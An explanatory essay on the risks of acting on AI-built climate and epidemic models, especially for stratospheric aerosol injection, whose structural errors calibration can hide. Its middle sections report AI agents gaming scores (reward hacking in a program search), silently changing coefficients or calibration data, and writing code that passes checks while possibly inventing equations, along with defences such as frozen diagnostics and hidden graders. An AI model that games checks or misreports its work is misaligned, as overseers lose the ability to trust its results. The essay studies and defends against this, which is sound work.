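# Acting on AI-built scientific models when their structural error is unknown

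## The decision and the two kinds of model uncertainty

A scientific model is a simplified representation of a real system, usually a set of equations that a computer solves. Governments rely on such models to plan flood defences, vaccination programmes and energy supply. AI systems now build some of these models. They learn how the atmosphere behaves from decades of weather records, write simulation code and propose new equations. An AI-built model is one whose equations, code or learned weights (the numbers inside a neural network) came largely from an AI system.

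People also use some of these models to choose actions. Suppose an official must approve, limit or refuse an intervention to cool the Earth, proposed on the basis of an AI-built climate model. The intervention is large and slow to reverse, and nobody can test it at full scale beforehand. The model fits all available observations, but it may still omit or misrepresent a process that matters little today and would matter a great deal once the intervention began.

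Published research already comes close to this position. In *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026) warmed the oceans by 4°C in a physics-based model of the atmosphere, then used an optimiser, a program that searches for the best-scoring option, to choose how strongly to cool five bands of ocean. The chosen pattern removed about 92 per cent of the resulting warming over land. It also outperformed a uniform 4°C cooling of all five bands when the researchers tested it in two other models, one learned from data and one partly learned. They present the work as a demonstration of a method. The simulations changed sea temperatures directly, and the researchers list what that leaves out: the ocean's own adjustment, the change in radiation, the behaviour of the particles, a closed energy budget and the practical limits of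 deployment. An official who received only the 92 per cent figure could not infer these omissions from it.

### Stratospheric aerosol injection

The main case here is stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), a proposal to cool the Earth by adding reflective particles to the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. Most versions would release sulphur dioxide, a gas that turns into fine sulphate droplets, which reflect a small part of the incoming sunlight back to space. Aerosol optical depth (AOD) measures how much sunlight such a layer blocks. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. Pinatubo put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere in 1991, according to the climate scientists' website RealClimate (2009), and the planet cooled for a year or two. Cooling by roughly 1°C might take 8 to 16 million tonnes every year, according to a Royal Society estimate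 reported in Particle.news' *Royal Society Says Coordinated Sun‑Dimming Could Cool Earth*. The injections would have to be repeated because the droplets fall out within a year or two, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. According to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* briefing, SAI would mask warming without removing its cause, and if injection stopped abruptly, the masked warming would return within years.

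Small trials reveal little about the climate's response. Eruptions in 2008 and 2009 added 1.5 and 1 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, and instruments observed the resulting clouds well, yet RealClimate reports no detectable effect on climate. Robock, Bunzl and colleagues, in *A Test for Geoengineering?* (2010), concluded that only full-scale use would test the idea. *Can we test geoengineering?* disputes this, citing simulations in which a weaker deployment gave meaningful results within a decade, but such a trial would itself be a global intervention lasting years. The first decision therefore rests on models, and researchers have argued for two decades, on political as well as scientific grounds, over what those models can justify. In the GeoMIP project, several climate models have run the same solar geoengineering experiments, which gives outsiders unusually good material to examine.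 Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) is also better understood than the other leading proposal, brightening low clouds over the ocean, which the University of Exeter says looks harder to scale up. Gaps in the models of SAI are therefore hard to attribute to neglect.

### Four kinds of AI-built model

An emulator is a machine-learned model trained to reproduce observations or the behaviour of a slower physics-based model. A hybrid keeps physical equations for well-understood processes, such as the large-scale flow of air, and learns the rest from data (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*). In a third kind, the science is largely conventional, but AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) write the code. Gentine, Balwada and colleagues (2026, *legoESM*) used agents to build almost an entire Earth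 system model from a human-written specification. Agents can also search for the equations themselves by repeatedly proposing, fitting, scoring and revising them, as *STRIDE* (2026) describes.

The difference between a model's form and its numbers is especially clear in the search for equations. In the version that *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) tests, the language model writes the form of an equation and leaves the numbers blank, and a separate step fills them in from data.

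### Structure and parameters

A model's structure consists of the variables it contains, the processes it represents and the equations that connect them. *Structural uncertainty through the lens of model building* (Baldissera Pacchetti, 2020) defines structure as the number and kind of mathematical objects in the model and the relations among them. Parameters are the numbers in those equations that stay fixed while the model runs.

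A parent measures a child on every birthday from five to twelve. The heights run from 110 to 152 centimetres and rise by about six centimetres a year, so a straight line fits them well. The line's structure is the rule that height grows by the same amount each year, and its parameters are the starting height and the yearly gain. With a better tape measure, the parent could estimate the yearly gain to within a millimetre or two. The line would then predict, with a narrow margin of error, that the child will be 2.6 metres tall at thirty, because its structure doesn't allow for growth to slow and stop.

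A straight line cannot describe height from childhood to adulthood, because growth levels off. Changing the parameter values does not fix this. For example, a line through 110 centimetres at age five and 175 centimetres at age thirty is 24 centimetres too low at age twelve. Doubt about the yearly gain is parametric uncertainty, which concerns the values of numbers inside a model whose form is taken as given. The missing bend is a structural error, a mismatch between the form of a model and the real system that no choice of parameter values removes. The childhood measurements show no sign of this error, and the narrow margin of error is misleading because it covers only parametric uncertainty.

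In real models, it takes work to tell structural error from parameter error. Lamb (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Improve Imperfect Earth System Model Parameterizations?*, did this for one small process, the merging of cloud droplets into rain. Climate models cannot follow single droplets, so they use short formulas for the rate at which cloud water becomes rain. Lamb refitted the parameters of four published formulas to a very detailed droplet simulation, then tested the original and refitted versions on 100 simulations not used in the fitting. Most of the formulas improved substantially, and neural networks' advantage over them often shrank or vanished. Much of the apparent structural error had come from the parameter values.

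Lamb also had ten language models write and revise new formulas. Of 100 candidates, 19 beat the best published formula, but only two beat it after it was given new parameter values, and both did so by a slight margin. New structure helped a little, but most of the easy gains came from changing the parameters. The formulas were tested against another simulation because nobody can yet watch droplets merge inside a cloud over time. Any process missing from that simulation would have gone undetected.

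### Variability and human choices

Other uncertainties would remain even if the model were perfect. Natural variability makes some years and decades warmer than others without any outside influence. It is also uncertain how much people will emit and, with SAI, whether they will keep the injections going.

*A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) shows how to separate natural variability from differences between models, using ensembles, which are sets of model runs that show a range of outcomes. Runs of one model from slightly different starting points differ through natural variability, while differences between the averages of different models come mainly from the models' parameters or structure. For monthly land temperatures from 1979 to 2014, the variance between five AI models was 0.73 squared degrees, compared with 2.18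 between five physics-based models. The AI models were all trained on the same reconstruction of past weather, which presumably explains much of their similarity. In an experiment with the ocean surface 2°C warmer, the variance between the AI models roughly doubled to 1.42, though with a wide margin of error. Someone who saw only the historical runs could have mistaken their small spread for a reason to be confident in the models.

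More measurements narrow parametric uncertainty, repeated runs show the range of natural variability, and separate runs for each policy account for human choices. A structural error can remain after all of these steps.

### Known rivals and unknown errors

Sometimes scientists can at least name the competing structures. El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, alternates with cold events, and in the east the warm events tend to be stronger. One explanation is a feedback between ocean and atmosphere that is not proportional to the temperature change. Another is random disturbance whose strength depends on the state of the system. In *SciExam for ENSO*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave twelve AI agent systems the same 35 years of Pacific observations and asked each for a small model. Nine of the models scored close to or above a published one. When inessential terms were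 removed, the nine fell into two families, each compatible with one of the explanations, although the task had mentioned neither.

With two rival models like these, an official can run the proposal through both and see whether the decision changes. If it doesn't, the official can act before the scientific disagreement is settled. When the structural error is unknown, the official has no rival model to run, and it is also hard to assign the error a probability. In an argument that Baldissera Pacchetti reviews, the philosopher Roman Frigg and colleagues doubt that there is any non-arbitrary way to measure the space of possible models, and without one a statement such as "90 per cent likely" has no firm basis. They add that in nonlinear systems, where effects are not proportional to causes, even a slight structural error can make the probabilities used for a decision unreliable.

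Baldissera Pacchetti is less pessimistic. Some of the simplified formulas in climate models rest on theory and on evidence that small, fast processes separate cleanly from large, slow ones, so their structural uncertainty is lower. Formulas that modellers chose ad hoc deserve less trust. An official can therefore ask which parts of the model the recommendation depends on and what supports them, though the answers will not quantify what is missing.

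Running a model many times does not reveal what its structure leaves out. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) observes that most energy studies that explore uncertainty vary only the input data, and that the most influential uncertainties may lie outside anything the model can express. For example, ClimateBench, an established training set for climate emulators, had four input variables, and none of them captured the effect of stratospheric particles on sunlight. *Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow Matching for Climate Emulation* (2025) identified this gap and had to add aerosol optical depth as an input before an emulator could learn from simulations of stratospheric aerosol injection. No amount of training on the original four variables would have fixed the problem.

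### Adequacy for purpose

Every model of a complex system has some structural error, and modellers sometimes deliberately distort a process to make the whole model perform better. Requiring a model to be true would therefore rule out all of them. Philosophers of science ask instead whether a model is adequate for a purpose. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, defines a model as adequate for a purpose in a certain type of use if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose. The type of use includes the user, the method and the circumstances. Parker's example is a model that hurricane forecasters use to predict whether the sea will rise above a dangerous level in the next 48 hours, in a climate like today's. In a different climate, they would need new evidence that the model is adequate, and its past successes might carry little weight.

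Climate scientists already make such distinctions. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* describes how they excluded some recent models, or gave them less weight, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables.

Scientists can check a model often when they use it to forecast, but not when they use it to judge an intervention. Winsberg and Harvard, in *Scientific Models and Decision-Making* (2024), point out that forecasters can score a weather model nearly every day, whereas scientists can make a comparable check of a climate model only about once a decade, and then only under present conditions. They can never observe the climates that rejected policies would have produced.

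With SAI there is also a physical reason for caution. Clouds respond to temperature and, separately, to greenhouse gases, which alter the flow of heat radiation around them. Temperature and greenhouse gases rose together in the historical record, so observations alone cannot separate their effects. SAI would hold temperature down while the gases stayed high. Beucler and colleagues warn that a model trained purely on historical data could fail under these conditions, however well it forecasts. They favour hybrids that calculate radiation explicitly, and some of them help to build one. Early evidence supports the warning, at least for emulators. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models of the atmosphere. The models reproduced the historical climate as well as a conventional model did, but their predictions diverged in tests outside their training conditions.

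### The order of the work

The official first finds out what the AI system produced, which data it used, and who checked the model. The official then considers why a close fit to observations can leave the model's structure in doubt, and tests the model under the conditions that the intervention would create. If other models agree, the official has to judge how strong that evidence is when the models share data and assumptions. An optimiser's recommendation needs a separate check, because a search through many options tends to pick one whose benefits the model overestimates.

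It is useful only then to compare the options, including refusal, across rival models and to add an allowance for errors that no available model contains. An option that still looks acceptable should start small, with measurements that can expose a fault and a workable way to stop. Experienced researchers disagree about whether such steps are enough for SAI. Because of such disagreements, a government should settle early who reviews the model and who has authority to approve the intervention.

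## Finding out how an AI-built model was made

An official who receives an AI-built model usually also receives a comparison with past observations. Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, warns that past success is a weak reason to trust an opaque model in a new setting. He finds better reasons in the workflow around the model, such as theory that constrains its training and screening that catches its errors. A large intervention always creates a new setting, so a reviewer has to ask about the workflow. The reviewer most needs to know which data the AI system used, what score it was optimizing, which checks it could see while it worked, and which parts of the model someone has compared with an independent reference.

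### Data from after the forecast date

A case from epidemic forecasting shows how much the first of these can matter. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects weekly forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions from dozens of teams and combines them into an ensemble forecast, which has long been the benchmark. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) compares this ensemble with a Google system called ERA. In ERA, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, a computer scores each version, and a search procedure chooses which version to rewrite next. Each search tried 2,000 versions. For every forecasting period of the 2024–25 season, the researchers selected a program by its performance over the preceding six weeks. They scored the forecasts with the weighted interval score, which penalises both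 inaccuracy and badly judged ranges of uncertainty, so lower is better. ERA averaged 26 and the CDC ensemble 29.

The CDC's teams made their forecasts in real time. ERA made its after the season, using admissions figures as they stood on 1 May 2025, which Aygün and colleagues disclosed in one sentence of their methods. Hospitals report late and correct their figures, so ERA had better data than the CDC's teams. To measure the effect, Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, grouped the forecasts by how much the latest available figure later changed. ERA and the CDC ensemble scored the same where it changed by 1 per cent or less, but ERA scored 31 per cent better where it changed by more than a quarter. A single forecast date, 28 December 2024, when holiday reporting was poor, accounted for 28 per cent of ERA's total advantage. Bracher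 and Funk conclude that information from after the forecast date explains virtually all of the 11 per cent gain.

ERA's programs still performed well, matching a strong ensemble even where the figures barely changed. A revised version then made forecasts in real time during the 2025–26 season. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revised version's combined forecasts matched or beat the CDC ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus. Bracher and Funk find this result convincing because the figures did not yet exist when the forecasts were made, so they could not have leaked. A reviewer would also want to know that the professor who runs the public influenza and COVID-19 leaderboards is a consultant on the project, as Google Research (2026) discloses.

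If epidemic forecasters doubt that a model's test data was really unseen during development, they can wait one season and test the model on new data. One season isn't enough to settle that doubt for a climate intervention, so a reviewer has to establish from records whether the test years were kept out of the model's development.

### The score and the visible checks

A search through thousands of versions tends to find whatever raises the score, including tricks that don't improve the model. Researchers call this reward hacking. In tests on past seasons, Martinson and colleagues found that measuring errors on a logarithmic scale prevented it. They also used an automated judge to check that the programs implemented the intended scientific theories.

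Another defence is to hide the score. In SciExam for ENSO, the El Niño exercise, Zhang and colleagues gave twelve agent systems six hours each to build a small climate model offline, in three stages. Each agent first turned raw observations from 1980 to 2014 into five monthly series: sea temperature in the central and eastern Pacific, the depth of the warm surface layer in the west, an ocean current and a wind. It could go on only when its series matched a correctly processed version, so all twelve worked from the same data. In the second stage, the agent had at most 90 minutes to write its own diagnostics, the programs for judging its model. The researchers then froze these files so that the agent could not gradually relax its standards to fit whatever the model already did. In the third stage, the agent built and revised the model and could run the diagnostics but not edit them.

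The agents never saw the real graders, which ran three tests:

- In the test of statistics, the model runs freely for 2,300 simulated years, and the grader compares the strength, timing and variety of its El Niño events with the record from 1950 to 2019.
- In the test of reconstruction, the grader supplies some of the five variables and checks how well the model recovers the others. A model can have the right statistics and still connect its variables wrongly, and this test is meant to expose that.
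- In the test of forecasting, the model predicts up to twelve months ahead within 2015–2024, years withheld from the agents. It has to beat the simple assumption that current conditions will persist.

The first two tests each counted for 30 per cent of the overall score and forecasting for 40 per cent. A published model that Zhang had helped to develop scored 0.378. Six of the twelve systems beat it, led by Claude Fable 5.1 with 0.515, Kimi K3 with 0.479 and GPT-5.6-Sol with 0.443. Three more came close to matching it, and the weakest system scored 0.054. The published model reproduced the statistics best, scoring 0.727 to Fable's 0.715, but its developers had used observations from all three test periods. The agents' advantage came from reconstruction and forecasting. Fable's forecasting score of 0.274 means that its errors were roughly 27 per cent smaller than those of the persistence forecast.

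The count of six depends somewhat on choices that a summary might omit. The same six systems beat the published model with equal weights, but only five do if statistics count for 40 per cent. The count also uses the model each agent had when time ran out. Eight would have beaten the published model if the researchers had used each agent's best saved version. They decided against this because only the hidden graders could identify that version, so the same test would have been used to both choose and evaluate the models.

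Withheld years can also leak through a language model's training data, since El Niño records are easy to find. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran Fable again with every calendar year replaced by a relative label. Its final model scored 0.463, lower than before but still well above the published model. This suggests that the agent did not depend on recalling dated events. In another run, the agent had web access and calibrated its model to an outside list of El Niño events instead of the supplied data. Its best score was 0.475, compared with 0.531 offline. A reader could not have detected the change of calibration data from the finished equations, which is a good reason to ask for the agent's logs.

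Each of these conditions and each of the twelve systems had only one run. The scores therefore describe particular models and give little idea of how a system would do on a second attempt. One run also cannot show whether the score fell because the dates were missing or by chance.

### Different structures with the same score

In a further run, Fable could read scientific literature but not fetch data. Its best version scored 0.528, almost the same as the 0.531 it reached offline, but the two models had different designs. The offline agent had tried a structure based on known physical processes, abandoned it when its first calibration was unstable, and fitted all twenty-five possible linear connections among the five variables. The agent that could read the literature kept the process-based structure and included only connections with a physical explanation.

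Zhang and colleagues used ablation to examine more systematically which parts of a model's structure matter. They took the nine models that beat or approached the published one, removed groups of terms, refitted the remaining coefficients and scored the results with the same graders. They kept a reduced model if it retained at least 95 per cent of the overall score, at least 90 per cent of the score on each test, and the asymmetry between warm and cold events. Five models reduced to the nonlinear feedback and four to linear dynamics with state-dependent disturbances, which are the two rival explanations of that asymmetry.

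GPT-5.5's model could be reduced to either a nonlinear or a linear version. The nonlinear version scored 0.398 and the linear one 0.395, and the researchers counted the model among the five nonlinear ones because of that 0.003 difference. Elsewhere they warn against ranking models that differ by about 0.01.

| Model | Statistics | Reconstruction | Forecasting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published model | 0.727 | 0.323 | 0.157 | 0.378 |
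| Claude Fable 5.1, final model | 0.715 | 0.639 | 0.274 | 0.515 |
| GPT-5.5, final model | 0.412 | 0.595 | 0.252 | 0.403 |
| GPT-5.5, reduced to nonlinear feedback | 0.390 | 0.600 | 0.251 | 0.398 |
| GPT-5.5, reduced to state-dependent disturbances | 0.387 | 0.590 | 0.255 | 0.395 |

The two reductions of GPT-5.5's model score almost the same on every test, so the results don't show which mechanism is at work. The tests were demanding, with hidden graders and ten withheld years. More years of the same kind might eventually distinguish the two mechanisms, but an official can't assume so. The mechanisms could respond differently if an intervention changed the Pacific's average temperature or winds, and none of the three tests covers that situation.

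The ablation also showed that the composite score can miss the loss of a feature the model is supposed to explain. In three of the nine models, the researchers could remove both the nonlinear feedback and the state-dependent disturbances while keeping the scores within their limits. Warm and cold events then became nearly symmetrical, although the two explanations are meant to account for their asymmetry. The researchers noticed this because they compared the simulated temperatures directly with the observed ones, whereas someone who relied on the composite score would have accepted those models.

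Some reductions raised the score. Fable's rose from 0.515 to 0.542. This is weak evidence that the simpler model is better, because the same graders selected the reductions. The reduced models are still useful as alternatives for testing a proposed intervention, but users can't make that comparison if the builder delivers only the winning model.

### Comparing the parts with independent references

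SciExam tests a whole model by its behaviour. Individual parts can sometimes be checked more strictly, by comparing them with a trusted program that already does the same job. Gentine and colleagues relied heavily on such programs when AI agents wrote their Earth system model, legoESM, over nine months. legoESM has about 620,000 lines of model code, far more than a reviewer can read, and about 824,000 lines of tests.

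The scientists wrote a specification that listed the quantities the model had to conserve, the units and signs it had to use, and what each component had to achieve before they would accept it. Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Codex, an OpenAI agent built on a separately trained model family, reviewed every substantial change and often found subtle errors or questionable choices. A reviewer from a different family is presumably less likely to miss the same errors as Claude, though both families learned from much of the same published science.

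After review, agents tested the code in four stages. They first wrote small tests for individual pieces of it. They then compared single processes, such as the spread of a wave, with results known from theory. Next they ran standard benchmark cases with several processes switched on together. Finally, they compared full simulations of the atmosphere or the ocean with established models. Wherever possible, they checked the code against a reference implementation, usually the original program for the same equations, and required the results to agree within a set tolerance.

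In the ocean component, calculated rates of change matched the reference model to three or four digits across most of the ocean, but errors in a few cells beside undersea slopes were as large as the values themselves. Those cells help set the strength of the current around Antarctica. The team found the errors by adding up each term in the equations over important regions and comparing the totals with the reference model's. This also showed that the agents had left out freshwater runoff from land and had changed some coefficients to keep the simulation stable. Another fault left marks in the simulated wind along the edges of the grid. The usual error statistics did not detect it, so the team added image comparisons to its tests.

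To assess a proposed intervention, a reviewer needs to know how closely the model matches a reference in the places and processes the intervention would affect, not just how closely it matches on average.

Comparing a model with a reference implementation can show that agents copied the equations faithfully, but even a perfect copy omits any process missing from the original. Gentine and colleagues found fewer well-defined, openly shared benchmark cases for the land surface, sea ice, the cycling of carbon and nutrients, and the coupled system, in which all the components interact, than for other parts of the model. They could still compare the land model with measurements at several sites and with an established land model. When the land model started with too little carbon in northern soils, the agents changed its parameters and structure until the amounts looked realistic. That may have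 improved the model, but the soil estimates used to guide those changes can no longer serve as an independent test of it. The response to stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) depends on the coupled system, and the global benchmark runs of legoESM did not couple the atmosphere to a changing ocean. Its developers call it a demonstration that is less complete than established models.

legoESM does make structural comparisons much easier. It offers more than 160 interchangeable process schemes, and a user can swap one for another by changing a single line. The team compared ten schemes for convection, the rising of warm, moist air that produces much tropical rain, with detailed cloud simulations. Their errors differed by a factor of up to about seven. Calibration cut one scheme's error score from about 8.2 to 2.8 but changed most of the others little. A reviewer could ask them to repeat a recommended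 intervention with several of the schemes, a request that would mean substantial extra work in most older models.

### When structural checks pass too easily

In a study of formulas for cloud droplets merging into rain, Lamb found that agents are generally better at writing code that passes formal checks than at writing code that predicts more accurately. In one experiment, Lamb gave ten language models published papers and had each model turn four known formulas into code, ten times per formula. Lamb tested whether the code ran, conserved mass, stayed stable for six simulated hours and allowed automatic calculation of gradients. For the easiest formula, 99 of 100 attempts passed all four checks. For the hardest, 74 did, even though the papers supplied for it lacked the equations for the rates, which appear in a later part of the series that the models had not received. The models may have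 remembered the equations or made up substitutes, and passing the four checks does not show which.

In another experiment, an agent working with an expert's help tried to rebuild a published neural network from its paper and training data. It reproduced the network's design but not its reported performance over long runs, mainly because the training procedure was hard to recreate. A reviewer of a learned model therefore needs a full record of the training procedure as well as a description of the network.

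Lamb also warns that agents can produce large bodies of code with subtle or invented errors that people struggle to find. A formula that works well in isolation may also do worse inside a full climate model, where other processes can amplify small errors. For models that inform decisions on climate adaptation or mitigation, Lamb recommends independent review, automated tests of conservation and stability, and tests outside the training conditions. The AIMIP comparison found that atmosphere models diverged outside their training conditions.

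### Questions to have answered in writing

Scientists at European weather and climate centres expect people to read less of this code themselves. Dueben, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting*, argue that maintaining it will depend more on tests, specifications and records of where each part came from. They add that agents may reveal old defects as well as introduce new ones. The reviewing institution should ask the developers for those records and for written answers to the questions below. If an answer is missing, the official should treat that point as unchecked rather than assume the model is wrong.

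1. Which data did the AI system use, in which version, and when did anyone last revise them? The answer should cover data and papers that agents found for themselves.
2. What score did the search try to improve, and how many versions did it test?
3. Which checks could the system see or change while it worked? Who wrote them, and when did the developers freeze them?
4. Which data stayed hidden until the model was finished, and how many times did anyone score a version of the model on them?
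5. Who chose the final version, and had they already seen the results of the final tests?
6. If the developers repeated the whole process, did they get the same structure again?
7. Which other structures scored about as well, and what do they predict for the proposed intervention?
8. For each part that the recommendation depends on, what is the independent reference: theory, an older program, a more detailed simulation or direct measurement? How large are the differences where the intervention would act?
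9. What errors did the reviewers find, how did they find them, and did any of the reviewers have a stake in the project?

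## Why a well-fitted model can still have the wrong structure

Good answers to all nine questions would show that the developers tested the model fairly, but not that its equations have the right form. A scientist or an AI agent fits a model by adjusting its parameters until the output comes close to the observations, and that adjustment can hide a structural error.

### Calibration and model discrepancy

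Modellers call this fitting calibration. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, observed that people typically calibrated a model ad hoc and then predicted with the fitted values. Their alternative allows for the doubt that remains about the parameters and tries to correct for errors that even the best-fitting values leave behind. In simplified form, their equation is:

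observation = model(x, θ) + discrepancy(x) + noise

Here x stands for the conditions of the observation, such as the place, the date or the amount of sulphur in the stratosphere. θ (theta) stands for the parameters, and model(x, θ) is the output the computer calculates from both. Noise is random measurement error, which tends to average out over many observations. The discrepancy is the difference between reality and the model's output at its best parameter values. It varies with x in a way nobody knows in advance, and it doesn't average out.

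Many calibrations leave out the discrepancy, which amounts to assuming it is zero everywhere. The fitting procedure then treats any structural error as information about the parameters.

### The simple machine

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, used a deliberately simple example to show that this leads to biased and overconfident results. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, sets out the numbers. A machine turns effort into work. In theory, work equals θ times effort, where θ is the machine's efficiency. The true efficiency is 0.65, but the machine comes close to it only at low effort, because friction and other losses grow as it works harder. The true relation is:

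work = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

A modeller who ignores friction fits a straight line, work = θx, to measurements of a machine's work at efforts (x) between 0.1 and 4. With unlimited data, the slope settles at 0.565. The line's largest error in the measured range is about 0.09, at an effort of 4, where it gives 2.26 and the machine delivers 2.17. O'Hagan's reported standard errors imply random noise of 0.2 to 0.3 in each measurement, so a plot of the data would barely show the bend caused by friction. At an effort of 20, however, the line gives 11.3 and the machine delivers 6.5.

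The last column of the table multiplies each slope, plus or minus two standard errors, by 20.

| Measurements | Fitted slope | Standard error | Predicted work at an effort of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 | 10.1 to 12.4 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 | 10.7 to 12.1 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 | 10.9 to 11.9 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0 | 11.3 |
| *True values* | *0.65* | | *6.5* |

The true efficiency is three standard errors above the estimate with 11 measurements and between six and seven above it with 91, because the extra data narrowed the interval around a wrong value.

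O'Hagan also fitted the line to other ranges of effort. With unlimited data, efforts up to 2 give a slope of 0.605 and efforts from 2 to 6 give 0.529. If the straight line were the right structure, both ranges would give the same slope. A reviewer can therefore request a check that refits the model to separate parts of the data and tests whether the parameters change by more than their error bars allow. The check needs plenty of data. With 91 measurements in each range, the slopes are 0.611 and 0.528, nearly four standard errors apart. With 11 in each range, they are 0.549 and 0.533, and the check doesn't detect the structural error.

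In another of O'Hagan's examples, an object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. The modelled temperature also rises and falls, but the model's formula for the cooling is wrong. The real temperature peaks at 12.2 after 2.24 units of time. Fitted to 91 observations from the first unit of time, the model predicts a peak of 19.4 after 5 units. With observations up to time 2, just before the real peak, it predicts a peak of 14.8 after 3.6 units, with a standard error of only 0.13 on that time. Observations up to time 4 bring the predicted peak close to the truth, at 11.9 after 2.5 units. But the estimate of the initial heating rate, whose true value is 10, gets worse, rising from 10.6 with data up to time 1 to 12.8 with data up to time 4. The model fits the peak better because the heating rate has absorbed part of the structural error. Anyone who used that estimate in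 a different model would carry the error over.

### Why a discrepancy term does not settle the matter

The obvious remedy is to put the discrepancy back into the equation and estimate it together with the parameters. Kennedy and O'Hagan modelled it as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. In the simple machine, this distribution initially gives more probability to smooth curves close to zero, and the measurements then update it.

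This helps within the range of the data. Predictions at an effort of 1.5 become accurate and improve with more measurements. The range of plausible efficiencies becomes much wider and no longer shrinks misleadingly as data are added, though it still doesn't include 0.65.

More measurements cannot fix this, because the data constrain only the sum of the model's prediction and the discrepancy. At an effort of 2, the machine delivers 1.18. An efficiency of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.12 fits this measurement, and so does an efficiency of 0.5 with a discrepancy of +0.18. For any efficiency, some discrepancy curve reproduces all the measurements perfectly. Statisticians say that the parameters and the discrepancy are confounded.

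Beyond the range of the data, the measurements contain almost no information about the discrepancy. The estimated discrepancy returns towards zero, so the prediction moves back towards the calibrated straight line. The error bars widen, but O'Hagan warns that they may still be too narrow. In the example, the prediction remains acceptable at an effort of 6 and gets worse at higher efforts.

To separate the two, the modeller needs knowledge that isn't in the measurements. O'Hagan adds that friction causes no losses at zero effort, negligible losses at first, and growing losses after that. This means the discrepancy and its slope are both zero at the origin, and the slope is negative at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. With realistic constraints like these, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency. Predicting far outside the data also requires good knowledge of how the discrepancy behaves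 there, which O'Hagan calls seriously challenging.

Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) poses the same difficulty. Volcanic eruptions produce only brief pulses of sulphate, so a discrepancy estimated from them reveals little about a model's error under decades of continuous injection unless physical knowledge connects the two.

Baldissera Pacchetti contrasts two models to illustrate such knowledge. The first describes a weight on a spring moving slowly through a thick fluid. It combines Newton's second law, the law of springs and one measured number for the drag, so a physicist can work out where it should stop being reliable. The second is a weather model that forecasters have tuned to a coast in India. They trust it mostly because of its track record, and they could not use it in the Caribbean without substantial retuning and new tests. An emulator's learned weights are more like this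 tuning than like Newton's law.

### Reversed cause and effect

The straight line fails far from its data, but a model can also mislead an official about an intervention within the range of its data if it has cause and effect the wrong way round. Kaptein (2025), in *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making*, imagines an agency that finds more people in work among those who took its job training. The training may help people find work, or people with better prospects may be more likely to enrol. Both structures fit the same correlation, but expanding the programme would raise employment only under the first. Statistical methods can sometimes favour one direction, but only with strong assumptions about how the data arose.

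Kaptein proposes weighting the structures by their probabilities instead of picking the likelier one. Suppose there is a 60 per cent probability that the first explanation is right and the training works. Expanding the programme would cost 100 and bring benefits of 150 if the training works, and none otherwise. An agency that accepts the likelier explanation would expect a gain of 50 and expand the programme. If it weighted both explanations, it would expect a loss of 10 (0.6 × 150 − 100) and would not expand it.

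According to Kaptein, weighting the structures is worthwhile when they are all reasonably plausible and imply quite different effects, and when the losses depend strongly on the size of the effect. The analysis covers mainly two variables and two competing structures. The method would give no weight to a third explanation, such as ambition that leads people both to train and to find work, so it suits only rival structures that are already known, such as the two El Niño mechanisms.

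### Small structural errors in chaotic systems

In the simple machine, a small error in the equations causes a small error nearby and a large one far away. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* that nonlinear models face a worse problem, because even the slightest structural error can ruin their probability forecasts.

Their argument starts from chaos. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until they dominate the outcome, so forecasters run a model from many slightly different starting states and report probabilities. That works if the equations are exactly right. Frigg and colleagues tested what happens if they are slightly wrong, using an imaginary pond in which r is the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold. The model and the true law for the following week are:

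model: next r = 4r(1 − r)

truth: next r = 0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³)

The model's prediction for one week ahead is never off by more than 0.005. The error can grow quickly when each week's prediction becomes the starting point for the next. If the pond starts at 0.3, the model predicts 0.840 after one week, and the true value is 0.837. After eight weeks, the model predicts 0.448 and the true value is 0.345. After ten, the model predicts 0.043 and the true value is 0.347.

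Frigg and colleagues then ran both laws from 1,024 neighbouring starting states and compared the resulting probabilities. After two and four weeks the forecasts overlapped fairly well. After eight they were almost completely separate, so the model gave high probabilities to outcomes that did not happen and low probabilities to outcomes that did. They repeated this for 2,048 randomly chosen starting distributions. At eight weeks, the model's probabilities roughly matched the true ones in only about a quarter of cases, and in almost half they were about as wrong as in the first example.

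The four-week forecasts looked much better, so the researchers simulated a casino that used them to set its odds. Nine gamblers, who knew no more than the casino, each bet a tenth of their money every round on outcomes within a fixed band of probability. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had multiplied their money at least tenfold. Across the 2,048 starting distributions, most casinos with a capital of £1 million went bankrupt within a few rounds, and none lasted beyond about 40 rounds. So probabilities that look roughly right on a graph can still be costly to someone who relies on them repeatedly.

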